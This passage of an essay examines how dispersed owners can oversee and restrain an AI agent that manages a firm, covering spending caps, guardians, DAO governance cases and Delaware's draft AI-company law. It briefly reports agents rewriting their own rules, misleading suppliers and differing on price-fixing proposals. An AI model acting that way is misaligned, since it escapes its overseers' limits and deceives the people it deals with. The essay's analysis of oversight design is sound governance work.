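Since owners will often find out late, the firm has to limit how much the agent can lose in the meantime. If *c* is the most the agent can spend in a day, *n* the number of days before somebody notices a problem, and *a* the number of days it then takes to stop the agent, the most it can waste is

*c* × (*n* + *a*).

Suppose the $100 million firm with $10 million in the bank lets its agent spend $20,000 a day, and somebody notices after a week that the money is going to a worthless supplier. A guardian who can pause payments within a day limits the loss to $160,000. If the owners have to hold a 27-day vote, the loss can reach $680,000.

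A limit on each payment is much weaker than a limit on the day's total. If the agent may pay up to $10,000 at a time and makes 30 payments a day, it can spend $300,000 a day. That would empty the bank account on the 34th day, just as the owners' vote took effect.

The bank or payment software has to enforce the spending limit, and the agent must not be able to change it. Skyfall's Steve once rewrote its own rules. That was harmless, but an agent that could rewrite its spending limit would not be bound by it. Somebody also has to be available to approve exceptions, or the limit will block necessary spending, such as repairing a broken refrigerator. A spending limit also doesn't prevent the agent from doing harm that costs the firm no money, such as lying to suppliers.

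### Letting users slow the owners down

Lido, a service that pools people's ether and stakes it to earn income, gives its users a way to slow or stop governance decisions. Users receive a token called stETH as a claim on their ether, while holders of another token, LDO, govern the service. A hostile majority of LDO holders could change the software that holds the users' ether. The Block's *Lido DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power* reports that the LDO holders themselves approved a system called dual governance to reduce that risk.

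Under Lido's *Dual Governance 101*, an approved proposal normally waits four days, though Lido's user guide gives three. Users who object can lock up their stETH in protest. Once they have locked 1 percent of it, the proposal has to wait at least five more days, and the delay grows with the amount locked, to a maximum of 45 days at 10 percent. If the delay grows evenly, then locking *s* percent produces a delay of

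5 + 40 × (*s* − 1) / 9 days,

so 4 percent would delay a decision by about 18 days. The LDO holders can use that time to negotiate or cancel the proposal. If 10 percent of stETH is still locked when the delay ends, no decision can take effect until the objectors have withdrawn their ether.

The long delay is necessary because objectors cannot leave immediately. Lido's *Dual Governance* explains that Ethereum processes staking withdrawals in a single queue, which can take weeks or even months when many people leave. With a two-day timelock, objectors would still be waiting when the decision took effect.

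Lido's thresholds would suit dispersed owners too. In a firm with 50,000 equal owners, 500 of them, or 1 percent, could trigger the first delay, which is well below the median DAO's turnout of 4.3 percent. A minority worried enough to tie up its stakes could delay a decision without winning a vote. A competitor could abuse this by buying 1 percent of the firm, which would cost $1 million if the firm were worth $100 million, and it would get its shares back afterwards. The firm could limit this by letting each owner trigger only one delay a year.

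It could also give this right to customers with deposits or prepayments, who have more to lose than the owners if the shares are nearly worthless. But customers would mostly protect their own money, and they might not object to a change that served them well but broke the firm's mission.

### Leaving with a share of the treasury

MolochDAO, which began funding Ethereum software in 2019, let dissatisfied members leave with part of the treasury, which it called a ragequit. After a vote, the DAO waits before carrying out the proposal so that members can destroy some or all of their shares and take the fraction of the treasury those shares represent. Members who voted for the proposal must stay until it has been processed, so they help pay for it. If so many members leave that less than a third of the shares remain, the proposal fails. Many later DAOs copied this design.

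An exit right can make theft by majority vote pointless. Suppose a buyer with 51 percent of a DAO votes to take its $10 million treasury. If all the other members leave with their share before the transfer happens, they take $4.9 million, and the buyer gets only the $5.1 million that a 51 percent stake already carried a right to. Like a timelock, an exit right works only if the other members notice in time.

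The Nouns split of September 2023 was the largest test of such a right. Each day, Nouns creates and auctions a unique blockchain token of a cartoon character, called a Noun. The proceeds go into a treasury that Noun holders spend on publicity, such as a 32-foot donut in Los Angeles. In May 2023, the DAO adopted a rule that let holders of at least 20 percent of Nouns leave together and set up a new DAO with their share of the money.

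Blockworks' *Nouns DAO fork loses half its treasury in 3 days* describes the group that started the split as fiscally conservative members who were unhappy with the spending. The Defiant's *Nouns NFT Holders Opt To ‘Rage Quit’ Through New Fork* reports that 472 of about 845 Nouns left. Their holders took more than $27 million, and the original DAO kept $22.8 million.

Most of those who left seem to have wanted the money more than a better-run Nouns. The new DAO's rules let members cash out at any time, and within three days its treasury fell from 16,750 ether to 7,700. Members could cash out each Noun for 35.5 ether, but some had sold for under 30 in mid-August, so a trader who bought at 30 and left could earn about 18 percent in a month. Blockworks' *Nouns DAO is forking again* reports that less than 1,000 ether eventually remained. By then, the holders of another 62 Nouns had joined a second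 split from the original DAO.

After the split, the members who stayed talked about spending more of the treasury on building the brand, partly to make another split less tempting, according to Axios' *This NFT project break up is the crypto equivalent of Brexit* (2023). The exit right had protected members who thought the DAO spent too much, but many of them left, and those who stayed had a reason to spend faster. If an agent-run firm held cash that its owners could claim, its agent might similarly put the money into inventory or long leases, which are harder to divide.

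Leaving is also harder with a business than with a treasury. The $100 million firm has only $10 million in cash, so an owner with a $2,000 stake would get $200 if the cash were shared out. If the firm paid the full $2,000, it would run out of money after 5,000 owners, a tenth of the total, so every owner would have a reason to leave before the others. Owners who object to a breach of the mission can sell their shares instead, but then the firm loses the people who cared enough to object, as happened at Nouns.

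### DAOs that switched off the vote

Since 2025, several DAOs have suspended or ended token holders' votes. The people in charge usually said that voting made the organization slow or quarrelsome. In June 2025, Jupiter, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, paused votes for the rest of the year. Jupiter DAO's *Jup DAO FAQ* (2025) explains that Jupiter wanted to redesign the DAO, which was harder while votes were going on. The announcement quoted in The Defiant's *Jupiter DAO Pauses Voting After Backlash Over Team's Voting Power* also mentions a breakdown in trust. Holders continued to receive rewards for staking their tokens during the pause. Voting had resumed by February 2026, when about 75 percent of more than 480 million votes backed a pause in creating new tokens, according to The Defiant's *Jupiter Cuts Token Emissions to Zero*.

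The leadership of Scroll, a network similar to Arbitrum, stopped new proposals and voting in September 2025 while it designed a new governance model. Scroll's *Weekly Governance Recap* gives the aims as "alignment, efficiency, and sustainability". It adds that nobody recorded the calls about the change because they were too sensitive. The Block's *Scroll DAO Foundation to step back from daily operations* (2025) reports a plan for the DAO to answer to the Scroll Foundation, which would keep a veto.

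Voting later resumed, but in April 2026 Scroll's *Governance Update* (2026) proposed to dissolve the network's Security Council because it cost too much for how little it was used. The plan needed the council's consent but not a token-holder vote. Delegates asked why there was no vote and who would control the network instead. L2BEAT, a website that assesses such networks, records that four signatories from Scroll's team replaced the independent council of 12 on 1 June, and that any three of them can act. yyctrader's *Scroll Moves to Cut Security Council and Trim DAO as Struggles Mount* reports that Scroll's deposits had by then fallen 96 percent from their peak, to $24 million. Attackers have often chosen DAOs that had gone quiet, so a guardian can be worth paying for even in a year when it is little used.

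In June 2025, ApeCoin's holders approved a proposal to permanently give up all their governance rights, including their votes. It came from Greg Solano, chief executive of Yuga Labs, the company behind the Bored Ape Yacht Club. In *AIP-596*, Solano called the DAO's decisions slow and "often unserious" and complained that it wasted money on vanity projects. The proposal moved most of the assets to a new organization that Yuga Labs had set up and waived any power to revoke the decision. It gave holders no share of the treasury apart from money already promised for staking rewards.

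More than 99 percent of the votes were in favor, but they came to only 46.6 million of the one billion ApeCoins. Holders of less than 5 percent of the tokens therefore ended the rights of everyone else.

The efficiency argument would seem even stronger in an agent-run firm, where the managing agent can make hundreds of decisions in the time it takes the owners to hold one vote. The complaints at ApeCoin may well have been fair, and a firm should be able to drop votes that serve no purpose. But its founding documents could require a majority of all stakes, not just of those voted, to remove the owners' power to stop the agent or replace the guardian. They could also let anyone who objects to such a change leave with a fair payment.

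### Whether the owners control the brakes

In these cases, very few people held the strongest powers to stop an action. Nine council members could freeze $70 million at Arbitrum, and a few validator companies halted two networks after the Neutron attack. Even Lido's dual governance system for its users depends on small committees. One can force through decisions that have been stuck for a long time, and another could suspend the system during its first year. If a firm is safe only because a dozen experts watch it, its thousands of owners seem to add little to its safety.

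These few people can also become a threat. According to ENS's documentation, an attacker who captured its council could cancel every proposal, including one to remove the council. Arbitrum's council has far broader powers, and nine members willing to break the rules could probably use those powers to resist removal.

Defenders of guardians reply that the owners can still choose and dismiss them. Judging a few people once a year is much less work for owners than approving every contract. Arbitrum's holders had the chance to do this soon after the freeze, when they filled six council seats, as The Defiant's *Arbitrum DAO Elects Six New Security Council Members Amid Ongoing Kelp Fallout* reports.

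Voters' power to elect and remove council members protects them only if enough of them vote. A firm with the median DAO's turnout of 4.3 percent could not meet Arbitrum's 10 percent threshold for removing a council member. Low turnout also makes it cheaper to buy an election. Arbitrum's staggered terms help, because a buyer who won all six seats up for election in one year would still need three more members' votes to act. But the buyer could block any rescue, since that takes only four members. At ENS, a buyer with four seats could cancel every proposal.

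ENS deals with apathy by making the council's power expire. After two years, anyone can end that power unless holders have renewed it, so removing a captured council doesn't require a vote. In 2026 holders backed a two-year renewal that only the DAO, not the council, could extend. But if holders forget to renew an honest council, the treasury loses its protection.

The safest arrangement for an agent-run firm is probably a guardian that can pause the agent or cancel a payment but cannot spend money or give the agent new instructions. Each pause should end after a few days unless the owners extend it, and the guardian's term should end unless they renew it. The managing agent and its supplier should have no part in choosing the guardian. The owners would then depend on a few people to act quickly, but those people could not run the firm. If the guardian exceeded its powers, or the firm's operators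 refused to obey a valid pause, the owners would need a court to enforce the rules.

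## Using company law to hold the firm to its mission

A court can help owners only if the law recognizes the rule they want to enforce and gives them the right to sue. Both depend on the firm's legal form, which its founders choose before the agent starts work.

### What shareholders can take to court

In an ordinary US company, shareholders elect directors, who appoint and supervise the managers. Delaware, where more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated, requires every director of a corporation to be human. An AI agent can do a manager's work in a Delaware corporation, but a human board still supervises it. The directors owe the company a duty of care, which means informing themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting its interests before their own.

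A shareholder who believes that directors have broken these duties can bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Suppose the directors of the $100 million firm with 50,000 equal owners approve a worthless $2 million contract with a business that one of them secretly owns. If a suit recovers all the money, each owner gains only $40, so none of them would pay for the suit. But lawyers in such cases usually work for a share of the recovery, which gives them a reason to take the case and lets one shareholder sue without help from the other owners. At 20 percent, the lawyer earns $400,000 and each owner still gains $32.

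This doesn't work nearly as well when a breach of the mission makes money. The company then has no loss to recover, so the lawyer has no damages to share. A court can order the company to change course and award the lawyer a fee for that, but the fee is smaller or less certain.

Delaware courts also defer to directors' business decisions. Under the business judgment rule, which *AI In The C-Suite* describes, they presume that directors acted in good faith and in the company's interest. Delaware law lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, so a shareholder seeking damages from them generally has to prove disloyalty or bad faith.

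Shareholders face an equally high bar when they sue directors for failing to notice wrongdoing. *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box* quotes the Delaware test, under which directors are liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight. Such suits do sometimes go forward. In 2019, Delaware's Supreme Court allowed one against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no system for hearing about food safety. Directors of an agent-run firm who had no way to learn what the agent did could face a similar suit if the agent broke the law, but most breaches of a mission, such as selling cheap trinkets, are legal.

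Shareholders of listed companies also get information that token holders seldom have. An independent auditor checks the annual accounts and can confirm balances directly with the company's bank, so shareholders don't have to rely on the managers' word for the figures. An investor whose stake passes 5 percent and who may seek to influence the company must report the stake, the source of the money and any plans for the company within five business days. A public offer to buy shareholders out must stay open for at least 20 business days. The Neutron attacker, by comparison, staked the deciding tokens 12 minutes before voting closed. These rules mostly cover listed companies, though, and auditors check a firm's finances, not whether it is following its mission.

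### Narrower rights since 2025

Delaware cut back shareholders' rights in March 2025, after Elon Musk and others attacked its courts and moved companies elsewhere. Shareholders who suspect wrongdoing can demand to see company records before they sue, but the new law, Senate Bill 21, normally limits them to formal records, such as minutes, annual accounts and papers given to the board. In an agent-run firm, the best evidence would usually be the agent's log, which is not on the list unless somebody gave it to the board. The firm could make the relevant parts of the log available to shareholders by having its independent reviewer attach them to regular reports to the directors.

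Senate Bill 21 also protects more deals between a company and a shareholder who controls it. Except in buyouts that take the company private, a deal now needs approval only from a committee of disinterested directors or from a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders. Courts previously required both before they would defer to the board. Under the law, no one with less than a third of the votes counts as controlling unless they have the right to elect most of the board. If 28 percent of the other shares vote, as in the earlier example of a bought majority, a holder with about 22 percent can win every contested vote without legally being in control. The firm's charter would therefore have to include the safeguard suggested earlier, that the other owners approve such a holder's contracts.

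Texas went further in May 2025. Its Senate Bill 29 lets a listed company set a minimum stake, of up to 3 percent of its shares, that a shareholder or a group acting together must own to bring a derivative suit. Unlisted companies with at least 500 shareholders can do the same if they opt into part of the law. Tesla adopted the full 3 percent within days, when a stake of that size was worth more than $30 billion. At that threshold, 1,500 owners of the $100 million firm would have to join a suit that one shareholder and one lawyer could otherwise bring.

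A second Texas law lets some listed companies accept shareholder proposals only from holders with at least $1 million of stock or 3 percent of the votes. In the example, reaching $1 million would take 500 owners with $2,000 each. Owners who care about a mission should therefore check where the firm is registered and which of these limits it has adopted.

### Token holders who turn out to be partners

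Members of a DAO with no registered legal form may be liable for its debts but lack the right to sue its leaders.

In September 2022, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued Ooki DAO, which ran software for trading with borrowed money, for operating without registration. The agency delivered the court papers through the DAO's online forum and help chat. A federal judge in California accepted this and treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group that people can sue under its common name. Nobody appeared in its defense, and in June 2023 the court ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website.

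The court did not order any individual holder to pay. But the Commission had defined the association as the token holders who voted, and on that theory holders are safer if they don't vote. Such a rule would discourage voting, which is especially harmful in DAOs or agent-run firms where turnout is already low.

In the Lido case, a man who had lost money on Lido's token argued that the DAO had sold it illegally and that the DAO's large investors shared the liability. Under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a general partnership whether or not they mean to, and each partner can be liable for all its debts. In November 2024, a federal judge let the claim proceed against the DAO and three investment firms that had allegedly helped run it, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly. He dismissed the claim against a fourth, Robot Ventures, because the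 complaint said too little about its role. At this early stage, the judge had to assume that the allegations were true.

Registration removes most of this risk. Since 2021, Wyoming has let a DAO become a limited liability company, whose members generally do not owe its debts. The company may be "algorithmically managed", meaning that a blockchain program runs it. But unless the company's own documents provide otherwise, its members owe one another no duties of loyalty or care, only a duty to keep their agreement in good faith. Members also have no right to inspect records that are already on a public blockchain.

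In 2024, Wyoming added a nonprofit legal form for groups of at least 100 members, which Uniswap's legal entity, DUNI, uses. These groups can run a business and pay people for their work, but cannot pay dividends to their members. That might suit a firm whose owners care only about its mission, but it would not suit one that raises money by promising a return.

### A manager that cannot go to jail

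Courts have never been able to imprison a company, so they fine it, which costs its owners money, and punish the people who acted for it. When an AI manages the company, there are fewer people to punish. The AI has no savings or career to lose, and replacing it corrects the problem but does not punish it. The owners still bear the fine, though they may have known nothing about the offense.

The pressure then has to work through whoever owns, supplies or supervises the agent, and limited liability weakens it. Suppose an agent's plan would earn a gain *g* but might cause harm *h* to outsiders. If *q* is the chance that a court holds the firm liable and *K* is the money the firm has, the owners' expected cost is

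*q* × min(*h*, *K*).

A well-funded firm with an even chance of being held liable for $5 million of harm expects to pay $2.5 million. A firm with only $500,000 can pay no more than that, so it expects to pay $250,000, and its owners would expect to profit from a plan that earns $400,000. Owners of firms with human managers have the same incentive, but those managers might refuse to carry out the plan for fear of prison or disgrace.

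An insurer could restore some of the pressure, because it would have to pay for the agent's mistakes and could inspect the agent or charge more for a risky one. But insurers have little experience with such firms. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* calls Delaware's proposed company an "entirely new challenge" for those who insure directors and officers.

In 2014, the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that existing US law already allowed a company to operate without any humans. A person would set up a limited liability company, adopt an operating agreement that binds the company to follow a program's decisions, and then resign as its only member. The company would continue with no members, and the program would in effect own property and sign contracts through it. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, replied in 2018 that this depended on a strained reading of the statutes and that courts would probably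 not accept it.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, largely accepted Bayern's reading but saw it as a threat. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki predicted that such companies would do best in crime because there would be nobody to arrest. Governments often do not know who controls the companies they register, so they could not easily identify the ones a program controls. LoPucki also expected regulation to fail because states and countries compete for registration fees, and a company can move to the most permissive one.

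An agent-run firm with 50,000 owners differs from LoPucki's example because its owners can be found. But its agent would be nearly as free as the one in that example if none of the owners had the legal power or the motive to intervene.

### Delaware's company with one member

Delaware's proposal would give one owner that power. A subcommittee of the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) worked on a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which businesses are exempt from some rules. That work led to *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), a draft bill dated 2 June 2026 that would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), whose manager must be an AI agent.

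An AIC may have only one owner, which the draft calls its member. The member can sell its interest only as a whole, and the operating agreement cannot allow a second member, so thousands of people cannot own an AIC directly.

Dispersed owners can own the company that owns the AIC. The AIC's member may be a Delaware corporation, and nothing in the draft limits how many shareholders that corporation has. Only organizations registered in Delaware may apply to the sandbox, so during the trial a person could own an AIC only through one of them. If 50,000 people hold shares in the parent corporation, the apathy, delegation and vote buying described in earlier sections all reappear among those shareholders.

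An advantage of the extra level is that a corporation's directors are human and owe it legal duties. The parent's shareholders would elect these directors, who would choose and supervise the agent. This holds only if the parent is a corporation. The parent could also be a limited liability company, and Delaware lets such companies remove the duties of loyalty and care in their operating agreements.

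The parent's shareholders would have few rights in the AIC. As the AIC's member, the parent can read every record, but the draft doesn't give its shareholders that right. The parent also owes the AIC loyalty and care, but only the member can sue in the AIC's name, so the parent would have to sue itself for breaking those duties. Shareholders would need to bring a derivative suit on the parent's behalf against its directors.

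#### Purpose

An AIC must file a "reasonably detailed" public statement of the nature, purpose and scope of its business. The purpose can be anything lawful except banking, whether or not it is for profit. Most Delaware corporations declare only that they may do anything legal, so an AIC's statement would give a court much more text to interpret. If Andon Market were an AIC, its owner would have to file one description of the business, and the public would not have to choose between a website and the agent's instructions.

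The statement also has legal force. A member loses protection from liability if they let the AIC do business that they knew, or should have known, was outside its purpose. A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General can ask Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, to dissolve an AIC that acts outside its purpose, but the parent's shareholders are not given that right. The court can choose a milder remedy than dissolution.

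The member can amend the purpose at any time by filing a certificate. The change might put the AIC outside the application the state approved, which is a ground for suspension, but the draft does not require the parent's shareholders to vote on the amendment. A parent that wants to protect a mission would have to require that vote in its own charter.

#### Capital

The Secretary of State would set a minimum amount of capital. An AIC must hold at least that much in cash or safe short-term securities, and its total assets must exceed its debts, including possible future ones, by the same amount. It must also be able to pay its bills and have enough capital for its line of business.

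Suppose the minimum is $100,000, and an AIC has $150,000 in cash, $300,000 in total assets and $220,000 in debts. It has enough cash, but its assets exceed its debts by only $80,000, so the member must put in another $20,000. Creditors can enforce that duty. If the AIC is short of capital when it causes harm, the member may lose protection from claims that the AIC was merely the member's instrument.

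How well this deters harm depends on the minimum amount, which the draft does not specify. A minimum of $100,000 would do little in the earlier example, where $5 million was at stake.

#### The agent and its log

The draft would require the agent to document every action in a signed record. It would also make the agent's state of mind easier to prove in court, by presuming that the agent knows whatever it holds in memory or can derive from its training, and that it intended its actions and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. A supplier that Claudius or Luna had misled would not have to prove what the language model intended.

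If an AIC loses its agent, the member must run the business and appoint a new agent within 30 days. After 30 days without an agent, a court may dissolve the AIC. So if owners shut down an agent because they no longer trust any AI with the job, they cannot keep the AIC going under a human manager. They would have to move the business into another kind of company.

The member may also change the agent's structure, abilities or training, and has to amend the operating agreement only if the change makes the agreement's summary of the agent incorrect. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 behaved very differently when other agents proposed fixing prices, but the same short summary might fit both. Switching from one to the other might then require no amendment, and the parent's shareholders could be the last to learn of it.

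#### Supervision by the state

| Matter | What the draft provides | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | A committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice | Nobody can appeal its decisions to a court |
| Exemptions | The committee can waive state rules and licenses that an applicant names | The agency in charge of a rule can refuse; criminal and consumer protection law still apply |
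| Customers | An AIC may test its service only with a "counterparty", defined as an organization | Read literally, it could not sell to individuals |
| Suspension | The Secretary of State can suspend a participant at once and order its AIC dissolved | The participant can appeal to the committee but no further |
| Expiry | Each test lasts up to 24 months, the sandbox 30 months from its start, and the law 36 months from enactment | Legislators can extend the law |
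| Secrecy | Records that the state obtains are exempt from public requests | Officials may share them with other regulators and with grand juries |

The secrecy rule matters most to dispersed owners. If the state investigates an AIC, the company that owns it must not reveal the findings to the public unless a law requires disclosure. Securities law might require a listed parent to disclose them, but shareholders of an unlisted parent could learn of them only after the state had shut the AIC down. The sandbox committee may publish results during the trial and must publish a final report afterward.

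The draft prevents Bayern's memberless company, because an AIC with no member dissolves. It also bars one AIC from being the member of another. It does not expressly stop an AIC from owning an ordinary company that then becomes the member of a second AIC, though the committee could reject such an application.

### Supporters, critics and the bill's status

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) make the sponsors' case in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and Nay heads Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework. They argue that AI agents will do business whether or not the law provides for it, and that a ban would send them offshore, beyond the reach of any court. They also argue that a registered company with capital would give injured people someone to sue, and that a temporary trial would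 give legislators evidence. Their argument for moving first relies on the competition between jurisdictions that LoPucki describes.

Both sponsors could benefit from the new form, Norm Ai through new business and the state through fees. Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, reports that company taxes and fees bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. It also reports that Patibanda-Sanchez called a new type of company a "huge benefit" to the state. When a reporter asked the bill's main drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he replied "fair enough" but did not think any company would try it.

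Critics disagree about whether the liability shield is too strong or too weak. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called the shield excessively generous and poorly justified. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, asks why anyone would want to shield the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, but also reports that Ann Lipton, another law professor, questions whether the form would protect owners as intended.

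The text partly supports Lipton's doubt. A member can still be liable under other laws for its own conduct, so an injured business might sue the member for carelessly choosing or configuring the agent. The draft also removes the liability shield for willful violations of law, and it sets a low bar by counting a violation as willful if the offender should have known that the conduct was illegal. If courts read these provisions broadly, a member would have good reason to watch its agent closely, but few companies would volunteer for the sandbox.

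James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, on 26 October 2026. He asked for documents about safety assessments and the industry's role in the plan, and warned that his investigation could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, the committee complained of a "lack of transparency". The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter.

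*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported on 19 November that nobody had introduced the bill in the General Assembly. Legislators expect to consider it in 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, three-fifths of the members of each chamber must vote for it. No AIC exists, so nobody knows how a court would apply these rules.

### Who can enforce a public benefit corporation's mission

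The parent of an AIC could be a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a specific public benefit. Delaware created this form in 2013. The company's directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the stated benefit. This form is the obvious choice for owners who want a mission to have legal force, but the law gives them little power to enforce that mission.

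Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, and together they must hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Customers, workers and neighbors cannot sue, even if the company's stated benefit is to help them. In the $100 million firm, the two thresholds are equal, and 1,000 ordinary owners would have to join the suit. A much larger listed company is easier to challenge, since a single fund can easily hold $2 million of its shares.

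Winning a suit would be harder than reaching the threshold to bring one. Directors meet their duty if they were informed and disinterested and made a decision that a person of sound judgment could have made. A board that allowed cheaper goods to keep the shop open would almost certainly meet that standard. No shareholder is known to have won such a case in the 13 years since Delaware created this type of company. Companies may have kept their promises, but the cost of suing and the lack of damages to share would also explain the absence of wins.

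The company must report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years. Delaware does not require an outsider to check the report, though a company's charter can.

A public benefit corporation gives better protection against a small group that wants to drop the mission. Changing its charter takes the board's approval and a majority of all voting shares, so shares that nobody votes count against the change. If only 28 percent of the shares are voted, no amendment can pass, even if every voter supports it. At ApeCoin, by contrast, holders of less than 5 percent of the tokens ended everyone's rights. The majority requirement protects a good mission but also makes a badly worded one hard to correct.

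### Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation

Two AI developers, both public benefit corporations, have each given a separate body the job of guarding the company's mission rather than rely on ordinary shareholders. People manage both companies, but an agent-run firm or its parent could copy their structures.

Anthropic, whose shares were listed in November 2026, created a Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the company described it in 2023, the trust has five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. It holds a special class of shares whose only real power is to elect and remove some of the directors, a number that rises in stages to a majority of the board. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors. They can influence the company mainly through the directors they pick.

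The main doubt is how easily shareholders could overrule the trustees. According to Anthropic, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows AI companies, argued in 2024 that the trust might be powerless, because Anthropic had not published the size of that majority or the full agreement. Listing on a stock exchange should make such terms easier to judge, since listed companies have to describe control arrangements to investors. It might also strengthen the trust if the supermajority is a share of all stock rather than of votes cast, because every small shareholder who doesn't vote would then make the trust harder to change.

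Like dispersed owners, the trustees depend on others to tell them what is happening. Anthropic agreed to notify them of certain major decisions, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether part-time trustees learn enough to detect a breach that the managers do not report.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which still controls the business. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced that the foundation would own about 26 percent of the company, appoint all of the company's directors, and be able to replace them at any time. A safety committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, who had negotiated over the plan, welcomed a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security" and spoke of a continuing duty to hold OpenAI to it (Delaware News, 2025).

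The main doubt is whether the foundation is independent of the company. At the time of the restructuring, all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board. Directors who have approved a product launch for the company may find it hard to oppose it for the sake of the mission. The foundation's wealth is also largely its stake in the company, so a decision that protects the mission but lowers profits leaves it less to spend on charity. ArcaMax reports that Comer's committee opened an inquiry in May 2026 into possible conflicts of interest at OpenAI, including nonprofit money invested in startups.

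OpenAI's arrangement has an outside enforcer that doesn't depend on shareholders. Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reports that Delaware's Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads, served an investigative subpoena on the company a year after approving the restructuring. A subpoena can compel answers that a shareholder with a $2,000 stake could not get, though it is not a finding of wrongdoing.

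An agent-run firm could not count on the same attention. OpenAI is one of the best-known companies in the world, and the attorney general had bargained over its mission in person. A chain of shops that quietly replaced its durable goods with cheap ones would be a low priority for any prosecutor, so its trustees or directors would have to act without waiting for the state.
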